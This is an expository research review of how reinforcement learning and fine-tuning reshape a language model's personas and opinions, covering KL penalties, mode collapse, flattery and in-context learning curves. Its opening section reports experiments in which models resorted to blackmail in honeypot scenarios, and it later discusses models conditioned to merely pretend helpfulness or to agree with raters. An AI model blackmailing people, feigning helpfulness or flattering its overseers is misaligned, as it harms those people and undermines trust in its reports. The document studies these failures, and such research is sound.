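A separate automated audit covered a much wider range of misconduct. Training on honeypots didn't improve the model's results on this audit, but training on the advice did, even though the advice conversations looked much less like the honeypots. The released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included no such scenarios.

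A simple version of the persona selection model has trouble explaining this. If each refusal is evidence of a decent Assistant, 10,000 refusals should have been enough to establish that the Assistant is decent. A defender can reply that the refusals were evidence of something narrower. An Assistant with good principles and one that declines this kind of bait but is otherwise unchanged would both produce every transcript in the first dataset, so adding more of these transcripts doesn't change the ratio of their weights. The advice data can distinguish the two because the unprincipled Assistant is much less likely to give a user thoughtful ethical advice.

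Two results support this reply. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of the character Claude should have. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, close to the rate with no extra training, so the topic of the conversations wasn't enough to reduce it. Kutasov and colleagues also tried placing an instruction to stop at nothing in front of well-behaved training answers, which lowered misbehaviour further. This is the reverse of inoculation, because good conduct despite a ruthless instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

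But if the possible characters include one who is decent only in honeypots, the theory can explain narrow generalization as easily as broad. It makes a definite prediction only if we can say beforehand which characters are likely under the base model. Few pretraining documents would feature someone who is principled in only one type of workplace conflict, so the theory probably should have predicted that the honeypot data would generalize better than it did.

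Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change those starting plausibilities. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the test, and then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the character seemed to depend partly on the name, because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a honeypot when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

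OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for a similar method, applied in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. Documents about misaligned AI made one model less aligned on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, documents about good AIs and documents about bad ones led to little difference. The two projects used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In Bayesian terms, later evidence can overwhelm a change in the prior, and reasoning training may supply a great deal of evidence.

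Predicting how far the effects of training will spread is still a research problem at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists the basic science of generalization among the interpretability team's current research directions, and says one reason for the team's work is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Experiments so far suggest that weights tend to be shared to a degree that depends on the training data, so sharing can't be assumed for any particular trait.

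### Many characters fit the same reward

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) described a version of this problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, before most of these experiments. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned on something, which they judged plausible but uncertain. They pointed out that even if the hypothesis is true, the reward doesn't determine what the model is conditioned on. Training for helpfulness might condition it on "This is a very helpful AI", "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", or just "The following text is helpful", since all three are consistent with a high reward.

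A reward for beauty might likewise teach the model to aim at beauty itself, at whatever the rater finds beautiful, or at what a flatterer would produce to win the rater's approval.

For example, if raters reward one-boxing answers to a plain statement of Newcomb's problem, at least three versions of the Assistant would receive the full reward.

| Version of the Assistant | Plain question | User says they would take both boxes | A different decision problem |
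|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that one-boxing is rational | one box | one box | answers as one-boxers do |
| Agrees with whoever is judging | one box | two boxes | agrees with the user |
| Has learned the expected answer to this puzzle | one box | one box | answers as before training |

All three earn the same reward on the plain question, so their weights keep the ratios they had in the base model, even with a smaller β or a longer run.

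More varied prompts help. If the training set includes users who announce that they would take both boxes, and raters still reward one-boxing, training starts to reduce the flatterer's weight. To distinguish the believer from the character who has learned the expected answer, training needs other decision problems, or perhaps answers that explain their reasoning, which made the difference in the honeypots. However, no finite set of prompts excludes every alternative, because some version of the Assistant always behaves well on exactly those prompts, and only its low weight in the base model keeps it from mattering.

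The raters' inconsistency adds to the difficulty. They usually score one answer at a time for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and nobody asks them whether the answers could all come from the same person. An agreeable answer may win a comparison even if, over many conversations, the raters would prefer an Assistant willing to contradict them.

### A character and its opinions

Training can determine the Assistant's character without determining its view on Newcomb's problem. A reader could know that someone is honest, patient and well informed without knowing whether they would take one box or two.

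Suppose that the base model's mixture is 40% one-boxing text and 60% two-boxing text. Suppose also that 2% of the one-boxing text and 3% of the two-boxing text sounds like a helpful assistant, and that training removes everything else. Then 2.6% of the mixture survives, which takes a KL divergence of ln(1/0.026), or 3.65 nats. That is a drastic selection by most standards, but it only lowers the share of one-boxing from 40% to 31%, a shift of 0.41 nats in the log odds. If the same percentage of each kind of text had sounded like a helpful assistant, the share would have stayed at 40%.

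The reverse is also possible. Rewarding only one-boxing could settle the opinion while still letting the model write as any character who one-boxes, such as a professor, a gambler or a medieval merchant.

When training doesn't settle an opinion, the persona selection model allows for two different outcomes. The remaining distribution may contain some Assistants who one-box and others who two-box, so each conversation gets one or the other. Or it may be concentrated on a single Assistant who finds the question hard and sets out both sides. An Assistant might also have a view but decline to give it, because raters preferred answers that don't take sides.

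The phrase "the model's opinion" may be ambiguous. Kutasov and colleagues took models trained on documents about the constitution and asked about their values and beliefs in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, and they still differed in Claude Opus 4.5. A model could therefore report one position on a disputed question as Claude's and another as its own.

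Repeated sampling distinguishes some of these cases. Suppose we put Newcomb's problem to a model in a hundred fresh conversations. A 31-to-69 mixture of convinced Assistants should produce about 31 defences of one-boxing and 69 of two-boxing, and each Assistant should stick to its answer if the user asks again later in the same conversation. A single undecided Assistant should give both arguments in every answer. An Assistant hiding its view could do the same, so to detect it we would have to look at what it does when a task forces it to choose.

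## The view that real training is not conditioning

The theorem identifies the model with the highest possible score. It doesn't guarantee that a training run finds that model, that the training code computes the intended penalty, or that the developer uses a penalty at all. Some researchers also doubt that developers should want the tilted distribution.

### A dispute over what the penalty is for

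When Korbak presented the Bayesian argument in an online forum in 2022, Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, objected that a developer should often aim for a model with no randomness. A model that has to choose an answer should give the one that looks best given what it knows. If users want variety, the developer can reward it directly, for example by asking for a solution on the assumption that all earlier attempts failed. Christiano saw no reason why staying close to web text would be a good way to get ten different answers, and considered it more of a hack. He did see practical uses for the penalty, which keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

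Evan Hubinger, who later co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagreed and thought it very important that RLHF produce a true conditional of the original model. Christiano probably expected that people would one day give good feedback even on whether a model is telling the truth. Hubinger did not expect this. If the feedback stays bad, staying close to existing data limits how far a model can exploit it. He added that some developers may want a model that predicts the world well. For them, staying close to the data is a principled aim, and the feedback only selects which conditional distribution they get.

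Jacob Hilton, who has studied how models exploit learned rewards, argued that almost any method that raises the reward and limits how much the model changes should work, as long as the total change is small. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already restricts how far each update can move the model, so Hilton said a developer who tunes it well can remove the KL penalty.

Hilton's substitute measures each update from the latest model rather than the base model, so many small updates can add up to a large change. Training may still amount to conditioning, though. By Song and Zhu's result on repeated rounds, 100 exact updates with a local β of 10 would give the tilted distribution for β = 0.1, and 10,000 would give the one for β = 0.001. In this ideal case, the developer sets the overall β by choosing when to stop training.

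The argument between Christiano and Hubinger is harder to settle because they want different things from a model. Someone who asks for the best answer to Newcomb's problem has no use for a 40/60 split and may not mind if training removes it, but removing it would take away useful information from a person asking what informed people think.

### A target that is already one-sided

A trained model has undergone mode collapse when it concentrates its outputs on a few of the many acceptable ones. GX-Chen and colleagues show that even a perfect training run can cause this, because the tilted distribution it reaches is often concentrated on a few outputs.

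Suppose one-boxing essays receive a reward only 0.1 higher than two-boxing essays. The reward then adds 0.1/β to the log odds for one-boxing, which start at −0.41. The two are equally common at β = 0.247, and two-boxing keeps its majority at any higher value. At β = 0.1, one-boxing has 64% of the weight, and at β = 0.01 it has 99.993%. In general, β determines whether the optimum favours answers with a higher reward or answers that were already likely under the base model.

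Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either, because equally rewarded answers keep their base-model ratio. If the base model gives one correct answer a hundredth as often as another, the trained model does too, and someone who draws ten answers probably won't see the rarer one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, although training hasn't changed the ratio.

They call their correction to the rewards Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch of answers, the algorithm picks out those above a quality threshold and finds the one with the highest probability under the base model, the anchor. Every good answer y then receives the anchor's reward plus

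β × ln(π0(anchor)/π0(y))

In the tilted distribution this bonus cancels π0(y), so all good answers become equally probable. In the earlier prime-number example with β = 0.5, the reward for 29 would rise from 1 to 1.20. The primes 23 and 29 would then each have 45% of the probability, and 27 would have the other 10%.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, by asking it for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often, with no loss of correctness. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat prompts. The model trained with MARA gave 4.1 distinct kinds of answer on average, or 4.6 with the KL penalty reversed, against 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model. It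 also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model that was not used in training, but one measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. In a search for drug molecules, MARA found slightly more good candidates than the standard method, 6,834 against 6,569 on one task.

The answers 1 and 2 earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the base model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, and this is consistent with the optimum if that preference was already extreme. But the runs that settled on 2 can't have been converging to the optimum, because no value of β makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more common one.

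A probable reason is that the score hardly changes when a model misses this part of the target. Suppose every essay on Newcomb's problem earns a reward of 1, whichever side it takes. A model that drops one-boxing entirely has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. At β = 0.001, that lowers its score by 0.0005, about as much as one failed answer in 2,000. The optimum still has a 40/60 split, but randomness in a training run can easily outweigh such a small incentive to keep it.

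MARA wouldn't preserve the split either. It gives equal weight to individual texts, not to viewpoints, so the weight of one-boxing would depend on how many good one-boxing essays are possible rather than on how often people write them.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* gives a rival explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. It argues that minimizing the usual divergence is "mode-seeking", meaning that training reinforces the first high-reward answer it finds and stops exploring alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from distributions that are too simple for their target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks settles on one peak, but a more flexible distribution can cover both. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a language model is flexible enough to match the tilted distribution.

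### When the network cannot represent the target

Dymetman argues that real training often isn't conditioning. A network can easily memorize one correct answer, since it only has to make one token very probable at each position. To match the filtered model, which is the original model restricted to outputs that pass a test, it has to adjust the probabilities of the possible next tokens at every step according to which continuations will eventually pass. For some simple tests, no standard language model can do this exactly.

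If the network can't reach the target, training looks for the highest-scoring model within reach. Dymetman illustrates the consequences with five possible outputs, of which the first three pass. The base model gives them probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, so the filtered model gives the three passing outputs 20%, 44% and 36%. One of the alternatives copies the filtered model except that it fails 7% of the time. Another fails only 2% of the time, but gives the third output 88% of the probability. A further alternative always gives the first output. From these distributions, one can work out the scores at two values of β:

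| Model | Passes | KL from base model (nats) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Close copy with 7% failures | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided, with 2% failures | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Always the first output | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model is best in both columns. If training can't reach it, the close copy is the best alternative at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it comes last, behind even a model that gives only one answer. The lopsided model does better than the close copy once β falls below about 0.064. As β falls, a small gain in the pass rate outweighs any loss of variety.

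Dymetman also ran a small experiment in which the network really was too limited. Each output was a sequence of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and it passed if the first and last symbols matched. The network chose the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it couldn't check whether it matched the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model puts about 49% on the six other passing sequences. The network could have come much closer to the filtered model, but its outputs would then have passed less often.

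When Dymetman gave the network both earlier symbols as input, it could represent the target exactly, but training from the base model still collapsed at small β. The reward for passing pushed the network towards a single answer before it got close to the filtered model. Starting from a solution found at a larger β greatly reduced the problem, so developers might do better to lower β gradually.

He offers all this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The prediction seems more worrying for mathematics than for opinions. Whether a long calculation is right depends on details scattered throughout it, but a model can keep both sides of Newcomb's problem just by choosing a side early in each essay with the right probabilities, which the base model already does.

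A possible remedy is to minimize a different divergence, one that penalizes a model for missing parts of the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that diversity research has largely overlooked this option. According to Dymetman, the approach improved both first-attempt success and success over many attempts in the paper's experiments.

### How common answers crowd out rare ones

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the reward term itself. In their simplest case, a model has one adjustable number for each possible outcome, and a higher number makes that outcome more probable. Training adjusts the numbers in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The number for outcome i then changes at the rate

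p_i × (r_i − average reward)

where p_i is the outcome's current probability and r_i its reward. The factor p_i is there because the model samples common outcomes more often and so learns more from them. If two outcomes both earn an above-average reward of the same size, the more common one grows faster, which makes it more common still.

We can apply this to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that half of the base model's essays break off unfinished, and that the finished ones are split 40/60 as usual. Finished essays earn 1 and unfinished ones earn 0, whichever side they take. Treating one-boxing, two-boxing and unfinished essays as three outcomes, the rule gives these results:

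| Unfinished essays | One-boxing share of finished essays, by conditioning | One-boxing share, by the rule above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (base model) | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 40% | 31% |
| 1% | 40% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 2.5% |

The minority view nearly disappears although no one preferred the other side. Exact conditioning on finished essays would have left the split alone.

Sinha and colleagues say that this happens whatever the optimization algorithm and regardless of KL regularization, but their proof leaves out the KL penalty. With an exact penalty, the highest-scoring model keeps the 40/60 split, even when β is small and pulls training only weakly towards that model. The algorithm also matters. The exact local steps in Song and Zhu's result multiply the probability of every finished essay by the same factor, so they would keep the split even without a KL penalty.

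Still, experiments with ordinary algorithms show the predicted pattern. Sinha and colleagues set up two goals with equal rewards on a small grid. The model could reach the first by 35 paths and the second by 7. If all the paths were equally likely at first, conditioning on success would leave the second goal with a sixth of the samples. The model trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the first nearly every time.

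Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current group of samples. They compared this with ordinary GRPO, using a KL penalty in both cases, on three tasks in which language models had to find as many valid hypotheses as possible. The share of valid hypotheses found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for genetic interactions. The remedy makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so it isn't conditioning either. Our 40/60 split would become 50/50. Someone would also have to decide which essays count as the same outcome.

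Variety can keep shrinking after a model has stopped making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached perfect accuracy on its training problems and then continued to lose alternative routes. They prove that, with a 0-or-1 reward, each update amounts to supervised training on the correct routes the model has just produced. Chance could therefore explain some of the loss, because a route that happens to go unsampled for a while becomes less likely to be sampled again. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

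### Code that computes a different penalty

Even a developer who includes a KL penalty may not get the one in the theorem. Nobody can add up log ratios over every possible text, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. The simplest estimate is the log ratio of each sampled text, ln(π(text)/π0(text)). The problem arises when the code uses this estimate to compute parameter updates.

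The KL divergence depends on the model through both the log ratio and which texts the model writes. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that software that simply differentiates the estimate captures only the effect on the log ratio. For the simplest estimate, that effect averages to zero, because the probabilities of all texts always sum to one. The penalty then adds random noise and does not hold the model near its base.

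GRPO usually works with a less noisy estimate:

π0(text)/π(text) − 1 + ln(π(text)/π0(text))

Its average is also the KL divergence, but when the code differentiates it for a single choice, the result is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π0 ‖ π). This mistake could protect minority views, because at small β the reversed penalty leaves a low-reward viewpoint with far more weight, as in the earlier Newcomb example. For whole texts, though, the code applies the penalty token by token to essays that the trained model writes. The combined gradient is then not that of any standard divergence between whole texts, so the protection may not carry over in full.

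In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested each estimate both by subtracting it from the reward and by adding it to the loss, the quantity that training differentiates and minimizes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Position | Effect on the gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple log ratio | reward | correct on average | stable |
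| Simple log ratio | loss | zero on average | often unstable |
| Less noisy estimate | reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| Less noisy estimate (as in GRPO) | loss | biased, close to the reversed penalty | stable |

Only the first arrangement targets the tilted distribution. It also produced better models than GRPO's version. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores averaged 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. For Llama, the larger gain was in mathematics.

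The effect of the error depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point. Tang and Munos found that the correct penalty and GRPO's version gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about the same reward for a given KL divergence. That model had stayed close to its starting point, where the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal. When they trained the same model to imitate a much larger one, which required a much bigger change, the correct penalty steadily reduced the divergence, while GRPO's version made little progress. They suspect that long reinforcement learning runs could show a similar gap, but did not test this.

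In large training runs, developers often save time by training a model on answers that a slightly older version of it wrote. Shah and colleagues point out that none of the four arrangements is then exactly right, but the two stable ones still kept training steady in cases where it broke down without a penalty.

### Training with no penalty

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. The original GRPO includes one, but Dymetman cites Yu and colleagues, in their work on DAPO, and Liu and colleagues, in their work on "R1-Zero-like" training, who argued in 2025 for leaving it out because it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. The research institute Ai2 also used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, an open model it released in 2025. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes a penalty with a corrected gradient, but adds that a weak penalty or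 none can work better in areas such as mathematics.

Practice therefore varies with the developer and the task. Developers have less reason to keep a model close to the base model when a program can check its answers, because a correct answer is usually worth having even if it is very different from the base model's. But checkers have loopholes too, and *SAGE* warns that models may exploit flaws in the reward if developers remove the anchor. It changes the anchor instead, so that it encourages less common lines of reasoning wherever several look plausible. Learned rewards have many more flaws, so there is a stronger case for a penalty when training on human preferences. This kind of training probably has the most direct influence on a model's opinions.

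When the reward is yes-or-no and there is no KL penalty, every model that always passes gets the same score, including the original model conditioned on passing. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a model earned its full reward for mentioning Paris once, but it learned to mention Paris as often as it could.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal gave a reason to expect less drift than this. They found that, at similar success on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model on the new task. They argue that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions near the base model, even when the score does not reward closeness, because it learns from the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning learns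 from another source's answers, which may be far from those the base model would give.

If this tendency were exact, the conditioning account would still hold, because the filtered model is the closest to the base model of all the models that always pass. But a model can stay close to the base model and still lose much of a minority view. In the example with unfinished essays, when only 1% remain unfinished, conditioning gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats and keeps one-boxing at 40% of finished essays. Ordinary reward maximization gives a only slightly larger divergence, 0.76 nats, but cuts one-boxing to 17% of finished essays. Measurements of forgetting would probably not detect the difference between the two methods.

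This kind of collapse can therefore remove a viewpoint from the model's default answers when exact conditioning would have kept it, but the viewpoint may still be recoverable. Even the fall from 40% to 2.5% in the last row of that table is a shift of only 3.2 nats. Two sentences arguing for one-boxing, worth 2 nats each, would more than reverse it, provided that the trained network still responds to such sentences as the base model did. Bayes' rule would guarantee that response if training had changed only the mixture's weights, but for a network that missed the target, it has to be tested by experiment.

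## Whether training changes the weights or the viewpoints themselves

Suppose we fill the prompts of a base model and its trained version with the same two-boxing text and compare how they respond. On the reweighting view, the text has the same effect on both models, but the trained model starts with less weight on two-boxing. If training has selected one character firmly enough, two-boxing stays rare under any prompt of realistic length. If real training isn't conditioning, it may have damaged the two-boxing viewpoint itself. The trained model would then argue for two boxes badly, or only half the time, even when nearly all its weight was on two-boxing.

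Training can change the text within a viewpoint without damaging the viewpoint. In the earlier example of a reward for style, the optimum can make a viewpoint's text more formal, but it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded texts.

### A curve that separates weights from contents

Suppose a prompt lists several decision problems, each with the answer that two-boxers favour, and then poses a new one. The two-boxing viewpoint gives that kind of answer 90% of the time and the one-boxing viewpoint 30% of the time, so each example adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats, to the log odds for two-boxing. The chance of another such answer is the average of 90% and 30%, using the viewpoints' current weights.

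The table compares a base model with two trained models. In one, training has cut the log odds of the two-boxing viewpoint by 5 nats and changed nothing else. In the other, the two-boxing viewpoint keeps its starting weight of 60%, but training has changed the text it produces, so it gives the characteristic answer only 50% of the time.

| Examples in the prompt | Base model | Weight cut to 1% | Contents altered |
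|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 31% | 42% |
| 2 | 86% | 35% | 46% |
| 4 | 90% | 57% | 48% |
| 8 | 90% | 89% | 50% |
| 12 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Changing the weights shifts the base model's curve about four and a half examples to the right without changing its shape. Changing the viewpoints themselves lowers the curve's maximum and slows its rise, because each example now contributes only 0.51 nats. With no examples, the reweighted model appears to differ more from the base model than the model with altered viewpoints does, but from four examples on, the reweighted model is closer to the base model.

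Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a test. For two sources, their curve is

p(next example after n examples) = (w1 × P1^(Kn+1) + w2 × P2^(Kn+1)) / (w1 × P1^(Kn) + w2 × P2^(Kn))

Here w1 and w2 are the starting weights. P1 is the probability that the source of the examples gives to a single example, and P2 is the probability that the other source gives to the same example. K measures how much the model learns from each example. Fitting the curve before and after training shows which of these numbers changed.

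P1 is easier to recover than P2, because a long enough curve levels off at P1, while P2 has to be inferred from the shape of the climb. With many sources, many values have to be inferred this way. When Arora and colleagues let all of them vary freely, the curve fitted the existing data very well but predicted its continuation worse than any alternative they tried, so they used a version with fewer free values.

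### Five known sources

They first applied the test to a case where they knew the right answer. Using a dataset design from Xie and colleagues, they generated text in equal parts from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. They then trained small transformers of 1 to 16 layers on this text.

Networks with fewer than three layers didn't learn from examples in the prompt. In the deeper networks, the fitted starting weights came out roughly equal, as they should. When fitted to only the first 5% of the examples, the curve predicted the remaining 95% with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three curves with no Bayesian interpretation.

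The next experiment used supervised fine-tuning on text from one source, in amounts from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data. Smaller amounts changed the weights a lot and the contents little. The favoured source's weight rose abruptly once training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. With enough training, the contents of the other four sources also deteriorated, at about the same point for models of every size. A large model could therefore lose some of its information about the other sources while its weights had changed less than a small model's.

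The abruptness may be partly an effect of the scale, since a steady change in log odds can look like a jump in the weights. For example, a gain of 3 nats in log odds raises a source's weight from 20% to 83%.

The damage to the four disfavoured sources doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the supervised fine-tuning objective has no KL penalty or other term that would preserve the model's performance on text outside the training set.

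The results for direct preference optimization (DPO) are harder to reconcile with conditioning. DPO trains on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model, and in theory it has the same optimum as KL-penalized training. The preferred text in each pair came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the others. DPO damaged the contents of all five sources, including the favoured one, whereas conditioning would leave them unchanged if the reward depends only on which source a text comes from. All the curves, including the Bayesian one, also fitted worse as training went on.

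This probably happens because DPO's training objective depends only on the relative likelihood of the two texts. A model can improve its score while making the preferred text ten times less likely, if it makes the rejected text a thousand times less likely. The lost probability goes to text outside the training pairs. Other researchers had already reported this failure. In the case of Newcomb's problem, training a model to prefer one-boxing essays could make it worse at writing them.

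### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared the public base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta post-trained the instruct version to follow requests. Their tests included three sets of two-choice questions about undesirable personality traits, with answered examples in the prompt, up to as many as would fit.

The instruct model had a lower fitted starting weight on these traits than the base model, but with enough examples, nearly all the weight moved to the trait in both models. Arora and colleagues read this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the weights but not the viewpoints themselves, perhaps because it uses far less computation than pretraining.

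This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with known sources. The instruct model learned better from examples on most datasets, and the base model's performance degraded in places, so the two curves differ by more than a shift. Llama also has no known components to check the fitted weights against.

Other curves fit real models about as well as the Bayesian curve. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.160 for a logistic curve, and 0.164 and 0.168 for two kinds of power law. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian updating, but don't claim to have shown that language models update this way. The fitted weights therefore describe the model's behaviour and may not correspond to anything inside it.

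### Moral nihilism and the price of more evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger support for the arithmetic. It uses five sets of 1,000 questions, one set for each persona. One persona is a moral nihilist, another believes that life has no meaning, and the other three have dark personality traits such as narcissism. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. "Yes" fits the persona for only half of the statements, so a model can't match the persona by always answering "yes".

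They changed two things at once in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One was the number of answered examples in the prompt, N. The other was the strength, m, of a vector added to the network's internal activity, much like the persona vectors described earlier. Their equation adds the two effects:

log odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

The constant b is the starting log odds, and a, γ and α are numbers fitted to the data. When fitted to some steering strengths, the equation predicted the behaviour at others with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to become the more likely source of the answers, with a correlation of 0.97.

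So at least one change inside a network, steering, acts like a change of starting weight. It moves the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, and the examples in the prompt count as much as before. Post-training could plausibly work the same way, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't test that, since all their models were already post-trained. They also fitted averages over many prompts, and strong steering broke the pattern. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

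The exponent 1 − α affects whether a viewpoint is recoverable. Because it is below one, each new example adds less evidence than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first example adds 2 nats and α is 0.5. Cancelling a deficit of 10 nats then takes 25 examples, instead of the five needed if every example added 2 nats. A deficit of 1,000 nats takes 250,000 examples, far more than most prompts can hold, instead of 500. If arguments for two-boxing lose force at a similar rate, a small β can make a viewpoint impractical to recover through prompting without changing its contents.

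Essays are harder to study than yes-or-no questions. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's judgements of emotions such as happiness and sadness as it read stories sentence by sentence. They could predict those judgements from the network's internal activity, but they note that the evidence in free text varies widely from passage to passage. One paragraph of a two-boxing essay might provide 5 nats of evidence and the next almost none. A smooth function of the number of paragraphs would then fit badly, even if the model were updating perfectly.

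### A rule that training hid

In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled both the starting weight and the later training. Their small transformers saw sequences of labelled points. In most sequences, a point's label was 1 if the point lay above some threshold, but in a quarter of the sequences it was 1 only if the point lay within an interval. Random errors flipped 8% of the labels, so a few unexpected labels near the top of the range could come from either noise or an interval.

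After this first stage of training, they removed all interval sequences and continued for another 20,000 steps. The models then behaved as if the starting weight on intervals had fallen from 0.25 to 10^−7.4, a drop of about 16 nats, or a factor of several million. Their response to evidence stayed within 0.03 of the curve for an ideal Bayesian learner with the new weight, on a scale where 1 is the response of a learner with the original weight. In this task, then, the further training changed the weight on intervals, but the models updated on evidence for intervals almost exactly as before.

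Li, Chen and colleagues could still read the evidence for an interval from the models' internal activity. When they resumed the original training, the models recovered the old weight and behaviour within 200 to 600 steps, at most 3% of the time spent suppressing them.

The researchers also tried rewarding correct labels directly, without removing any data. This left the starting weight unchanged but multiplied the log odds of the models' predictions by eight to ten. Fitting a curve to these predictions without correcting for this scaling could easily make greater confidence look like a change in the evidence, so they separated the two before comparing the models.

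Fast recovery alone doesn't prove that the networks had kept the rule, because an interval is simple and a trained network might learn it quickly from scratch. Ruling this out requires a control model that was never trained on the rule.

### What changes inside the network

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to write simple stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Two of the resulting models wrote twists in only 12% of stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. They then trained all of these models on stories with twists.

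| Steps of retraining | Two fine-tuned models | Control that never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44% and 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models had evidently kept something that the control lacked, although their stories no longer showed it. In simpler tasks, such as counting letters, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds what they call a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that remains intact. Removing 5 to 15 neurons sometimes restored the original behaviour. The exceptions were some runs with larger learning rates (bigger adjustments at each training step), in which fine-tuning also altered the underlying computation.

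*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bypass after using DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a language model trained on ordinary text, less toxic. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21 on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. No parameter changed much, including those in the parts of the network that promote toxic words. Many tiny changes together moved the network's internal activity away from the regions that activate those parts.

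Both studies found that the mechanisms had changed but the old contents were still there. On many prompts, bypassing the old contents would look just like lowering their weight. But a lower weight subtracts the same amount from the log odds under every prompt, whereas a bypass may work well on prompts like those in training and fail on others.

Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network still uses it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, measured the presence and use of information separately. Their small models chose among tokens that fell into classes. The reward depended only on the class, while the base model's preference among tokens in the same class depended on other clues in the prompt. A similar case would be a reward for formal essays on Newcomb's problem, whatever they conclude. Clues about the writer's side don't affect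 the reward, but the base model uses them to decide which side to argue.

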